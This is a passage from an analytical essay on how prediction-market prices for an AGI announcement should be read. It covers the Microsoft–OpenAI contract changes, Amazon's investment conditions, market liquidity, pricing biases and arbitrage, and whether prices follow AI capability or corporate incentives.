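No comparable record exists for AGI, and even the profit test depended partly on a forecast. A benchmark score would have been easier to check, but advanced systems have already passed average human scores in visual reasoning, English comprehension and competition mathematics, according to Stanford research that Reuters cites. If Microsoft and OpenAI had chosen one of those scores in 2019, they might have ended their partnership over a system that neither of them considered AGI. The Charter's definition depends on the economic value of a system's work, which may be impossible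 to measure until companies use the system widely, and laws or ethical concerns could delay that for years.

No regulator approves AGI the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs, so Microsoft and OpenAI had to create a panel to rule on AGI for their contract. They agreed to rely on its verdict before telling the public who would be on it. In biotechnology deals, by contrast, when the buyer and seller of a business disagree about the value of an experimental drug, the buyer can promise an extra payment if the FDA approves it by a certain date. The agency has its own procedures and reviews drugs whether or not a merger depends on the result.

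A prediction market contract on an announcement resembles a bond that pays on wind speed, except that OpenAI can decide when the wind blows.

### Fixed dates replace the clause

No lawsuit over AGI followed. On 27 April 2026, the companies settled when the revenue share would end, which had been uncertain. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft published the same text on its site. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also stops paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue.

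OpenAI now owes Microsoft about 20% of its revenue through 2030, up to the cap, whether or not AGI is declared. Under the October terms, a verified declaration at the start of 2029 would have ended Microsoft's share of revenue for 2029 and 2030. Without one, the published terms set no end date, so the payments could have continued long after 2030. Microsoft gave up that possibility, and any payments above the cap, in return for income that OpenAI can no longer cut off by declaring AGI.

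Neither company now benefits from the timing of an AGI declaration under the revenue share or the licence. OpenAI would not save money by announcing AGI, and Microsoft would not protect any payments by disputing the claim.

The published terms do not explicitly state that the AGI clause has ended. Willison inferred this from the phrase about technology progress, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Field reached the same conclusion for The Verge in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) called the phrase only "an apparent reference" to the clause. The announcement doesn't mention the expert panel or Microsoft's access to research. If the research term survived unchanged, a verified declaration could still end that access before 2031, but this is unlikely because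 Brockman has since said that AGI is no longer a contractual trigger.

The companies probably dropped the clause more because of cloud computing than because of AGI. OpenAI had already made deals with Google and Amazon, and Foley observed that the amendment seemed to give Microsoft's official approval to what was already happening. Microsoft had considered legal action over the Amazon deal, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Zhang Yaqi in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

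Microsoft also had a strong interest in OpenAI's continued growth. Foley reports that Microsoft's backlog of cloud orders was $625 billion and that OpenAI accounted for 45% of it, or about $281 billion. OpenAI could only honour those orders if it kept raising money and finding customers, including customers who preferred other clouds. Whether or not the companies agreed on what AGI is, Microsoft perhaps valued a partner able to pay its bills more than exclusive rights that might end at any declaration.

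### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have created another financial reason to declare AGI. On 27 February 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". The Information's *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* reported that the conditions could include OpenAI going public or achieving AGI.

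Amazon's regulatory filing confirms the first condition but not the second. According to the text reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, Amazon had to buy the remaining shares if OpenAI listed in the United States or met "specified milestones". Amazon redacted the main milestone from the public version, according to GeekWire. If OpenAI had reached it, Amazon would have had to pay within five business days. The commitment would have expired at the end of 2028.

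Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that AGI was not the hidden milestone. His remark fits the Microsoft clause, but Amazon's condition would have started a payment rather than stopped one, so the remark doesn't rule out AGI as the milestone. If AGI was the milestone, OpenAI had a reason to declare it before 2029, and Amazon would have wanted a say in whether the declaration was valid.

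The condition no longer applies. Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon didn't explain why it had paid. Amazon had the right to buy the shares whenever it wanted, so the payment isn't evidence that OpenAI secretly met an AGI milestone. According to the Financial Times, as retold by Zhang, neither condition had been met, and Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft.

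### Duties to the public

OpenAI has also made commitments concerning AGI to state officials. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed its 2025 restructuring in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups that monitor the company's compliance. OpenAI's mission remains to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. When directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

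These duties apply before anyone declares AGI. A committee of the non-profit that controls OpenAI can halt the release of a model, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays twice. The duties would also continue after a declaration, because OpenAI's mission concerns who benefits from the technology. Changing the mission would require the non-profit's written approval and 21 days' notice to the attorneys general.

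An announcement could still matter to the two states. If OpenAI said it had built AGI, officials might reasonably ask how it was ensuring that everyone benefited, and the company would find it harder to reply that the question was premature. That gives OpenAI a reason to avoid the term, though a much weaker one than a contract clause with billions of dollars at stake.

A promise in OpenAI's Charter is the closest thing to a remaining AGI trigger. OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. The Charter leaves the details to individual agreements but suggests a typical condition, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise could therefore take effect on the basis of a forecast, before AGI exists.

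OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to make that judgement late, because assisting a rival would mean giving up customers and perhaps computing power. Under the Charter's wording, it could refuse by arguing that the rival is further from AGI than the rival believes, has the wrong values or is careless about safety. The Charter names no outside panel to settle such a dispute.

The restructuring agreements make the promise harder to abandon quietly, because they require the company to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that the promise was still on OpenAI's website but saw little public indication of how the company regarded it. The groups asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to the promise and to describe any preparations for keeping it.

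A rival's announcement would not be enough to trigger OpenAI's promise to stop competing. If Anthropic officially announced in 2028 that it had achieved AGI, holders of Yes shares in Kalshi's any-company contract could collect while OpenAI rejected the claim and kept competing.

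## How far can the prices be read as probabilities?

In the first half of 2026, traders priced the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027 at about 5% to 15%, depending on the date and the venue. Contracts with later deadlines cost much more, and their prices sometimes contradicted one another. The prices roughly show what a few traders would accept, but when a share is cheap or its deadline is years away, the known distortions can be as large as the price.

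### Prices and the money behind them

| Date in 2026 | Contract | Displayed chance of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March | Kalshi, any company | 56% before 2029, 57% before 2030, 62% before 2031 |
| 3 April | Kalshi, OpenAI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
| 11 June | Polymarket, OpenAI | About 13% before 2027 |
| Mid-June | Kalshi, OpenAI | About 5% before 2027 |
| 21 September | Kalshi, any company | 77% before October 2028, 46% before 2031 |

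The March prices come from PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* and the April prices from Solflare. The April prices for successive deadlines are at least consistent with one another. They imply a 13% chance that OpenAI will announce AGI in 2027 if it hasn't by the end of 2026, and a 24% chance that it will do so in the following two years if it still hasn't by the end of 2027.

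The March ladder is harder to believe. It implies a 56% chance of an announcement before 2029 but adds only one percentage point for 2029 itself. If no company had announced AGI by the end of 2028, the chance of an announcement in 2029 would apparently be about 2%, before rising to 12% in 2030. Hardly anyone believes that. An error of a few cents in either price is enough to produce this pattern, so the differences between deadlines are much less reliable than the general level of prices.

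The June price on Polymarket was based on very little money. According to Struct, the $78,000 in trades by 11 June came from 504 traders, an average of about $155 each. Struct put the contract's liquidity, roughly the value of the offers waiting to be accepted, at $9,139. Traders were interested in AI, since a Polymarket contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June had a volume of $1.82 million.

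Struct's list of recent trades covers about six days, in which 11 orders were matched. Every trade involved one of two accounts, one selling Yes shares at 13 cents and the other selling No shares at 88 cents, so in practice these two accounts were setting the 13% "market forecast". Buying No at 88 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 12, so the gap between the buying and selling price was only about a cent, but the largest order was for 118 shares.

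Some other Polymarket contracts are far harder to move. In *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem*, Ed Kaim, founder of the trading-tools company Quantcha, looked at the contract on JD Vance winning the 2028 presidential election. Moving its price by a tenth of a percentage point took about $600,000 of orders. The AGI contract's liquidity was less than a sixtieth of that.

Even in a busy market, the price can differ from the traders' average opinion. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) cites a 2006 result by the economist Charles Manski. If traders have equal budgets, stake everything and care only about expected profit, a price of p is compatible with an average belief anywhere between p² and 2p − p². At a price of 13 cents, the average belief could be anywhere from 1.7% to 24.3%.

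The range is wide because the price depends only on how much of the money is held by people on each side of it. In Manski's model, a price of 13 cents means that people who put the chance above 13% hold 13% of the money, and people who put it below hold the other 87%. If the optimists believe 13.1% and everyone else believes zero, the average belief is just under 2%. If the optimists are certain of an announcement and everyone else believes 12.9%, it is about 24%. Real traders rarely stake everything on one contract, so the true range is probably narrower, but the average can't be located within it from the price alone.

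### The cost of waiting

A trader who is certain that no announcement will come still has to wait until the deadline to be paid. Suppose the deadline is four years away and she could earn 5% a year elsewhere. She will pay at most 82 cents for a No share that pays $1, because 82 cents invested at 5% would also grow to $1 in that time. If every sceptic reasons this way, none of them will bet against a Yes buyer who offers less than 18 cents. Yes can therefore trade near 18 cents even when there is no chance of an announcement.

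The Yes buyer also has to wait for her money. If she too wants 5% a year, a dollar in four years is worth 82 cents to her today, so she should pay 18 cents only if she puts the chance of an announcement at about 22% or more. The 18% price may therefore match nobody's opinion, since it lies between the sceptic's estimate and the buyer's.

More generally, let b be the buyer's estimate of the chance and s the sceptic's. The buyer will pay up to 82b cents for Yes and the sceptic up to 82(1 − s) cents for No. Together they must put up $1 to create a pair of shares, so b − s must be at least about 0.22. People whose estimates differ by less than about 22 percentage points have no reason to open a four-year bet with each other, which helps explain why long-dated contracts trade so little. Sceptics won't pay more than 82 cents for No, but Yes can still trade below 18 cents if someone who already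 owns shares sells them for less.

Interest on open positions shrinks the problem. On 4 December 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.5% a year on both cash and positions. A sceptic who wants a 5% annual return therefore needs the share price to rise by only about 1.5% a year. She can pay 94 cents for a No share she is certain will pay out in four years, which leaves Yes near 6 cents, instead of 18 cents without interest. The two sides need to disagree by only about 6 percentage points to trade.

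Kalshi pays this interest only to users in the United States and its territories whose average monthly balance is at least $250. It can also change the rate at any time, so traders can't count on earning 3.5% for four years.

Polymarket pays 4% a year on positions in "certain" markets. blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions* (2025) described those markets as political and geopolitical, such as the 2028 presidential election and leadership changes in Russia and China. An OpenAI contract apparently earns no interest. The lack of interest matters less on Polymarket than it would on Kalshi, because Polymarket's AGI question runs for only about a year at a time. In mid-June, with six and a half months left, the wait for payout could account for less than 3 of the 13 cents.

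### A later deadline at a lower price

On 21 September 2026, Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI was priced at 77 cents for an announcement before October 2028 but 46 cents for one before January 2031. These prices can't both be accurate probabilities. Any announcement that meets the first deadline also meets the second, so the later contract should never be cheaper.

On paper, a trader could profit without having any opinion about AGI. She would buy Yes for the 2031 deadline at 46 cents and No for the 2028 deadline at 23 cents, a total of 69 cents:

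| When a company announces AGI | Yes, before January 2031 | No, before October 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2028 | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| From October 2028 to the end of 2030 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Later or never | $0 | $1 | $1 |

She would make at least 31 cents on every 69 cents invested, a return of 45%. If no company announces AGI by October 2028, her No share pays then, and if one does, her Yes share pays once Kalshi settles the announcement. She should therefore receive the first dollar within about two years rather than in 2031, a return of roughly 20% a year.

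The cost of waiting explains little of this gap. A trader who wants 5% a year would pay 91 cents for a dollar in two years, or about 97 cents if Kalshi also paid her interest. Fees don't explain it either. According to Bürgi and colleagues, until April 2025 Kalshi charged traders who accepted existing offers 7% of P(1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars. At that rate, fees on the pair would be about 3 cents, leaving a return of about 18% a year.

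The most likely explanation is that nobody could buy the shares at those prices. Kalshi displays the price of the last trade, which may be old. In one example from Bürgi and colleagues, an inflation contract showed 28% because someone had last bought Yes at 28 cents, but a new buyer had to pay 32. Polymarket had a similar gap in November 2026. Its market *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 7% chance of a valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion, but a Yes share cost 11.1 cents.

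To buy No at 23 cents, the trader needs someone willing to pay 77 cents for Yes. If the best remaining bid is only 45 cents, No costs 55 cents. If the cheapest Yes share for 2031 then costs 50 cents, the pair costs $1.05, and the trader could lose money instead of making a guaranteed profit. OpenAI had also made its "AGI era" statement earlier in September, so one of the displayed prices may date from before that news and the other from after it.

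Even a real offer might be too small to bother with. If 100 pairs were available, the trader would tie up $72, including fees, for two years to make a guaranteed $28. A professional could earn more in an afternoon, and a casual bettor might never compare the two deadlines.

The ladder had a smaller inversion on 28 March, when PredictMarketCap showed 51% before April 2028 and 48% before July 2028. The equivalent pair would have cost 97 cents. Under Kalshi's old formula, fees would have been about 3.5 cents, more than the guaranteed gain of 3 cents, so traders could leave such an inversion in place indefinitely even if every order was current. The 31-cent gap in September is too large for fees to explain, which suggests that at least one of the two prices was out of date.

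### Two prices for one announcement

In mid-June 2026, contracts on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 traded near 13% on Polymarket and 5% on Kalshi. A trader could in principle have bought No on Polymarket for 88 cents and Yes on Kalshi for 5 cents. The pair would have cost 93 cents and paid $1 whatever OpenAI did, provided that both venues settled the question the same way. That 7-cent gain over six and a half months is a return of about 14% a year.

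The Quantcha article describes a similar gap in the odds of the Seattle Seahawks winning the next Super Bowl, which were 8.5% on Kalshi and 10.5% on Polymarket. Kaim thought Polymarket's price was wrong but that traders couldn't profit from correcting it, because they would have to hold No shares for nine months without interest. If Kalshi's price was right, a No share bought for 89.5 cents on Polymarket was worth 91.5 cents, a gain of 2.2%, which is less than the 3.3% or so that government bonds would have paid over the same period. The AGI gap was four times as wide and had less time to run, so the lack of interest on Polymarket accounts for perhaps 2 of its 8 percentage points.

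Trading fees account for even less. Struct recorded only $71 in fees on the Polymarket contract's total trading of $78,000, and Kalshi's old formula gives a fee of a third of a cent on a 5-cent share. Some people pay much more because of how they reach the market. Users of the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, for example, pay a fixed 4% on every Polymarket trade plus a variable fee of up to 7% that Polymarket sets, according to MetaMask's *How to trade predictions*. The fixed fee alone would be 3.5 cents on an 88-cent share, half the profit.

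Access is a more serious obstacle. A trader needs an account on both venues, funded with dollars on one and cryptocurrency on the other. By November 2026, Polymarket was directing US traders to a separate site. Many people who could trade on one venue therefore couldn't easily trade on the other to correct its price. The profit from doing so was also small. Even a trader who accepted all $9,139 of the offers at the best price on Polymarket, and found enough Yes shares at 5 cents on Kalshi, would have made less than $700.

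The rules could justify some of the price difference. An executive's remark might count on Polymarket but not on Kalshi, which accepts only OpenAI as a source. The trader with a share on each venue would then lose both bets. After fees of about a cent, she would expect to break even if she put the chance of that outcome at about 6%.

Wording could explain the whole gap only if traders attributed 8 of Polymarket's 13 percentage points to statements that only Polymarket would accept. They would then have to consider a disputed claim more likely than a clear one, which isn't absurd for a company whose executives talk about AGI so often. But traders making very small bets would also have to have thought carefully about the rules. Wording probably explains some of the gap, and the rest persisted because traders could make so little money by closing it. The "market probability" someone quoted that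 June therefore depended on which market they used, since one figure was two and a half times the other.

### How often cheap shares pay

Researchers can test prices across many contracts by checking how often shares at each price pay out. They have long found a "favourite–longshot bias" in betting on horses and sport, where bets on unlikely outcomes lose more money on average than bets on likely ones. For a contract on AGI before 2027, Yes is the longshot, so this bias would make the displayed probability too high.

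Bürgi and colleagues found that low prices on Kalshi greatly overstated the chance of a payout. They studied 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025, leaving out those with less than $1,000 in trading. Buyers who paid less than 10 cents a share lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. If a 5-cent AGI share were typical of the under-10-cent group, its real chance of paying would be about 2%.

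They used prices only from the last ten days before each market closed, when the cost of waiting is negligible, so their result applies most directly to the price of a "before 2027" share in late December 2026. For longer periods, they cite earlier work by Page and Clemen on InTrade, a prediction market that has since closed. Longshots there were also overpriced well before the deadline, and Page and Clemen showed that delayed payment could explain this.

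On Polymarket, the estimated size of the bias depends on whether each dollar or each contract gets equal weight. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades between November 2022 and March 2026 and calculated what each purchase would have earned, ignoring fees, if the buyer had held it until the market resolved. Every dollar spent on shares below 10 cents lost 19 cents on average, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 47 cents to a gain of 8. Giving each contract equal weight reduced the average loss to 6%.

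Grouping related contracts and giving each group equal weight turned the loss into a gain of 4%. An election with 20 candidates, each with a separate contract, counts once under this method instead of 20 times. Groups with many contracts tended to have worse returns on longshots, and so did the groups that attracted the most longshot money. A reader therefore can't correct the price of one AGI contract by subtracting a standard percentage.

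Their results for technology are more relevant, though the category includes much besides AI. Across 3,656 settled technology contracts, shares bought below 10 cents lost 21% when each contract had equal weight, a statistically significant loss. The loss per dollar spent was similar, at 19%, but could have been due to chance. At that rate, a 5-cent share would be worth about 4 cents. The Kalshi study by Bürgi and colleagues implies a much larger correction, partly because it included fees and didn't weight contracts by the money spent on them.

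Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured how the accuracy of prices changes with time. He used 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts, mainly from Kalshi, with Polymarket for comparison. For each type of contract, he fitted the equation logit(q) = a + b × logit(p), where p is the price, q is the actual frequency of Yes, and logit is the logarithm of the odds. If a is zero and b is 1, prices match frequencies. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so longshots are overpriced and favourites underpriced.

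On Kalshi, b averaged 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 when more than a month remained. To correct a price, raise its odds to the power of b, with a set to zero for simplicity. A 13-cent share has odds of 0.13/0.87, or 0.149. Raising that to the power of 1.32 gives odds of 0.081, or a probability of about 7.5%.

The result depends heavily on what kind of event an AGI announcement resembles. Le has no category for AI companies on Kalshi. With more than a month to go, b was 1.73 for politics but 0.96 for entertainment, where prices needed almost no correction. Applying these values to prices from 2026 gives:

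| Displayed price | If it behaves like entertainment | At the overall average | If it behaves like politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (OpenAI before 2027, Kalshi, June) | 6% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 13% (OpenAI before 2027, Polymarket, June) | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| 44% (OpenAI before 2030, Kalshi, April) | 44% | 42% | 40% |
| 62% (Any company before 2031, Kalshi, March) | 62% | 66% | 70% |

The corrections barely change prices near the middle of the range, but they can cut a low price by more than two-thirds. The small changes to the 2030 and 2031 prices are only weak evidence that those prices are close to the true probabilities, because Le groups together all contracts more than a month from closing. A contract with five weeks left gets the same correction as one with four years left, although tying up money for four years costs traders far more.

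The record of AGI contracts is too short to show which correction is right. Polymarket's and Kalshi's questions for 2024 and 2025 all resolved to No, but if the true chance of an announcement had been 15% in each year, independently, there would still have been a 72% chance of two years without one. No one can compare the prices for 2030 or 2031 with an outcome until those deadlines pass, unless a company makes a qualifying announcement sooner.

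## Do the prices follow capability or corporate incentives?

Even a perfectly calibrated price wouldn't show why traders expect or doubt an announcement. Someone who pays 11 cents for a Yes share may be judging how good AI will be by the deadline, or whether a company will want to use the word AGI. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 slightly favors corporate incentives, because an announcement price hardly changed in months when forecasters moved their capability estimates to earlier dates. That evidence is weak because these markets are so small that traders may not have been paying attention.

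### One price, opposite beliefs

Opposite views of capability can produce the same price, because the chance of an announcement is c × a + (1 − c) × b, where c is the chance of capability, a is the chance of an announcement with it, and b is the chance of an announcement without it.

Suppose Ana expects OpenAI to have AGI by the deadline but to be cautious about announcing it, while Ben doubts that OpenAI will have AGI but thinks it would probably announce it if it did. Both would pay 11 cents for a Yes share. Ana's price is 9 cents for the chance that OpenAI has AGI and announces it, plus 2 cents for the chance that it announces AGI without having it. For Ben, the same two amounts are 6.5 and 4.5 cents.

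They would react differently to news:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of capability | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of an announcement with capability | 15% | 65% |
| Chance of an announcement without it | 5% | 5% |
| Price | 11 cents | 11 cents |
| Price if capability becomes 10 points likelier | 12 cents | 17 cents |
| Price if a company with AGI becomes 10 points likelier to announce it | 17 cents | 12 cents |

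Each extra point of c adds a − b points to the price, which is 0.10 for Ana and 0.60 for Ben. If a and b were equal, even learning for certain that OpenAI had AGI wouldn't change the price. Price movements could therefore show whether traders think like Ben, whose price should move after a striking new model, or like Ana, whose price should move when what OpenAI gains from announcing changes.

Mistakes in settling the contract also affect the price. Suppose the true chance of an announcement is 11%, and the venue would wrongly reject a real announcement 10% of the time and wrongly settle as Yes 3% of the time when there was none. A Yes share is then worth 11% × 90% + 89% × 3%, or about 12.6 cents. Almost 2.7 of those cents come from the chance of a mistaken payout, and reflect neither AI progress nor OpenAI's incentives.

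### What a company gains and risks by claiming AGI

Now that the Microsoft clause has ended, OpenAI's known reasons for announcing AGI are ones any AI company might have. The announcement would be front-page news worldwide. It could attract researchers who want to work where the breakthrough happened, and customers undecided between suppliers.

The largest sums probably depend on investors. In November 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that OpenAI had raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion while Anthropic was nearing its share listing. A 1% rise in OpenAI's value would be worth $12.5 billion to its shareholders, more than OpenAI would have saved in a year by ending its payments to Microsoft, even with revenue of $50 billion. Anthropic has similar sums at stake. Polymarket traders that month gave a 66% chance that it would list at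 a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion.

Investors could also react badly. Suppose claiming AGI raises OpenAI's value by 2% if investors believe it and lowers it by 3% if they ridicule it. If r is the chance that they believe it, announcing raises the company's expected value only if 2r is greater than 3(1 − r), which means r must be above 60%. Better systems make a claim more believable, so capability affects the decision even if management cares only about the share price.

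A public listing complicates the timing of an AGI claim. US securities law restricts promotional statements around a share offering and lets investors sue over misleading ones. A company's lawyers might therefore want to delay the claim just when its bankers would find it most useful.

Politicians might also believe the company. If OpenAI said that its software outperformed people at most work, legislators could reasonably ask why the software needed no licence. OpenAI would also confirm the fears of workers who worried that its software would take their jobs. A lawyer for someone harmed by the product could quote the announcement in court as evidence that OpenAI knew how powerful the product was.

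A company can also announce its first AGI only once. If it announces now and next year's model is far better, the weaker model will have received the most attention. But if it waits, a rival may claim the title first. An executive who expects a competitor to announce in March has a reason to announce in February, regardless of what either company has built.

Nobody outside these companies can add up the gains and risks precisely. The gains and risks can also change within weeks while the technology stays the same, for instance when a company sets a date to go public.

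### How readily each laboratory uses the term

OpenAI is the company most attached to the term "AGI", which appears in its mission and its Charter, but its usage may be changing. On 6 September 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to develop better AI, seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI". OpenAI had just published two pieces that discussed it, one of which used the abbreviation RSI without spelling it out. If OpenAI's staff start to prefer that term, an AGI announcement becomes less likely even as the models improve.

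Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2024 essay that he disliked the term AGI and preferred "powerful AI". A statement that Anthropic had built "powerful AI" wouldn't satisfy a contract that requires the word AGI.

Google DeepMind readily uses the term AGI, but treats it as a scale. In 2023, its researchers proposed several levels of AGI and put ChatGPT and similar chatbots at the lowest, "emerging AGI". If DeepMind one day announced that it had reached a higher level, traders would have to argue about whether that counted as announcing AGI.

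These differences barely show up in prices. In March 2026, traders on Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* put the chance of an official AGI announcement before 2027 at 12% for OpenAI, 11% each for Anthropic and xAI, and 10% for Google DeepMind. If they had thought hard about each company's vocabulary, Anthropic would presumably have been well below OpenAI. But only ten people had traded, so the similar numbers probably reflect inattention more than a considered view that the four companies are alike.

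Traders ranked DeepMind last for announcing AGI soon, but a few months earlier two other Manifold markets had made it the favourite to develop AGI first, according to The Information. The difference makes sense if willingness to announce matters, but a two-point gap among ten traders is weak evidence.

### Prices around releases and contract changes

The available prices for an OpenAI announcement before 2027 are too far apart to show the effect of any one day's news:

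| Event | Nearest earlier price | Nearest later price |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5 | No dated price | No dated price |
| 28 October 2025: OpenAI and Microsoft add the expert panel | None, since Polymarket's question opened that day | 11% to 15% on Kalshi and Polymarket, apparently in December |
| 27 April 2026: the AGI clause ends | 15% on Kalshi, 3 April | About 12.5% on Polymarket, 11 May |
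| 8 May 2026: METR adds Anthropic's Mythos to its benchmark | 15% on Kalshi, 3 April | About 12.5% on Polymarket, 11 May |

GPT-5 was the clearest opportunity to claim AGI in 2025, and OpenAI didn't take it. Metaculus had asked 121 forecasters whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of its release, and the question resolved No. Capability could explain this, since GPT-5 may not have been good enough, but so could incentives, since OpenAI may have seen no advantage in making the claim while it was negotiating with Microsoft.

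Any price data from around the October contract change would have to come from Polymarket's earlier question, which covered only 2025. That question had two months left, so even a large change in OpenAI's long-term incentives might have had little effect on its price.

The April change is hard to use as a test, even in theory, because a trader could reasonably have bought or sold on the news. OpenAI lost a financial reason to declare AGI, which should make an announcement less likely. But a casual claim could no longer start a dispute with Microsoft over billions of dollars, so OpenAI also had less reason to avoid making one.

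Traders who relied on an unsigned summary on Polymarket's page in mid-May would have acted on a mixture of capability, incentives and an obsolete rule. The summary listed the end of the clause among the reasons for a low price, and added that current models fell short of AGI in generalisation and autonomy. It also counted the independent panel as a "high bar" for any AGI claim, although the panel belonged to the arrangement the companies had just ended and the contract had never required its approval.

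METR is a research organisation that measures the longest tasks AI systems can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. Its Mythos result came 11 days after the contract change, so the same two prices span both events. The prices also come from different venues, which were 8 points apart a month later. The shorter time to the deadline can explain the fall. If the chance of an announcement were the same every day, a price of 15% on 3 April would have fallen to 13% by 11 May without any news. Mythos was also Anthropic's model, so it was only indirect evidence about what OpenAI might soon build.

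Polymarket's price then moved without any obvious cause. On 18 May it was 14%, half a point higher than the day before, after only $10 of trading. Over about three days around that date, the price of a Yes share fell from 15 cents to 11 cents in trades recorded by Struct. As the price fell, one account bought 3,135 No shares for about $2,770, far more than anyone else spent. News that raised the probability of AGI by 10 points would move Ana's price by 1 cent and Ben's by 6. A single buyer who moved the price by 4 cents could therefore hide all of Ana's reaction and most of Ben's.

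Comparisons over longer periods are somewhat more useful, but they have to allow for the approaching deadline, because a flat price can reflect rising expectations when less time remains. Late in 2025, prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026. If the daily chance had stayed constant, that would have fallen to between 6% and 8% by 11 June. Polymarket's price was still 13%, so its traders in effect considered an announcement on any given day about twice as likely as before.

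Kalshi's price moved the other way. It was 15% on 3 April and should have drifted to about 11% by mid-June, but it was near 5%. Kalshi's traders seemed to grow less confident of an announcement during the first half of 2026, while those on the other venue seemed to grow more confident. Both groups had the same models and contract news to react to, so neither movement is good evidence about what that news meant.

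### Forecasts that don't depend on a claim

Several forecasts cover what AI can do instead of what a company says about it. If traders mainly follow capability, market prices for AGI declarations should move when these forecasts do.

The forecasting company FutureSearch compared what prominent forecasters had said about AGI over several years. Most of those who changed their estimates during 2025 moved them to later dates, but everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them to earlier ones.

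One of these forecasters is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. He predicts when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning AI so useful that a leading laboratory would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing evidence from the previous three months.

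Kalshi traders hardly reacted during the same period. Mammoth Times' *The Race to Singularity* (2026) reported their price for OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 as 42% in early February, and Solflare reported it as 44% on 3 April. With two fewer months left, the price should have fallen to about 41% if expectations had stayed the same, so expectations rose by roughly 3 points.

The formula gives a rough idea of what that rise could mean. If the same evidence raised traders' estimate of the chance of AGI before 2030 by 10 points, then a − b was about 0.3, between Ana's 0.1 and Ben's 0.6. If it raised their estimate by only 5 points, a − b was 0.6, the same as Ben's. Nobody asked the traders how much their estimate changed, and an automated coder isn't the same thing as AGI.

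Metaculus has two questions about "general" AI with detailed criteria. The stronger one requires a system to pass several tests, including assembling a model car from instructions and holding a long conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. The weaker one has easier tests and doesn't require robotics. Both titles require the system to be publicly announced, but its maker doesn't have to call it AGI.

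On 20 June 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were February 2033 for the stronger version and June 2028 for the weaker. By some point between late July and late October, they had moved to November 2030 and September 2027, bringing the stronger version forward by more than two years within about four months.

Manifold's best-known capability market, *AGI When?*, went in the opposite direction. Traders bet on when an AI system will be able to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. The market's expected year was 2032 in December 2025, 2036 in March 2026 and 2046 in May.

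| Forecast | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | Late 2029, around January 2026 | Mid-2028, April 2026 |
| Metaculus, weaker general AI | June 2028, in June 2026 | September 2027, in late July to October 2026 |
| Metaculus, stronger general AI | February 2033, in June 2026 | November 2030, in late July to October 2026 |
| Manifold, Turing test | 2032, in December 2025 | 2046, in May 2026 |
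| Kalshi, OpenAI announces before 2030 | 42%, early February 2026 | 44%, 3 April 2026 |

The 14-year increase in Manifold's average date is unlikely to reflect considered opinion. Moving 10% of the probability from 2030 to 2050 would raise the average by only two years, so a 14-year increase would require moving 70% of it that far. Other forecasters were moving their dates closer during the same months. The cause is unknown, though a few large trades could have produced the shift. A market with capability-based rules can therefore have prices as odd as those of an announcement market.

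Traders on narrower questions had little doubt that capability was rising. In June, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* put the chance that an AI system would score at least 80% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, at 98.9%. They put the chance that METR would report a task length of more than 20 hours for the best model at 96%. At the time, contracts on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 were trading at between 5 and 13 cents.

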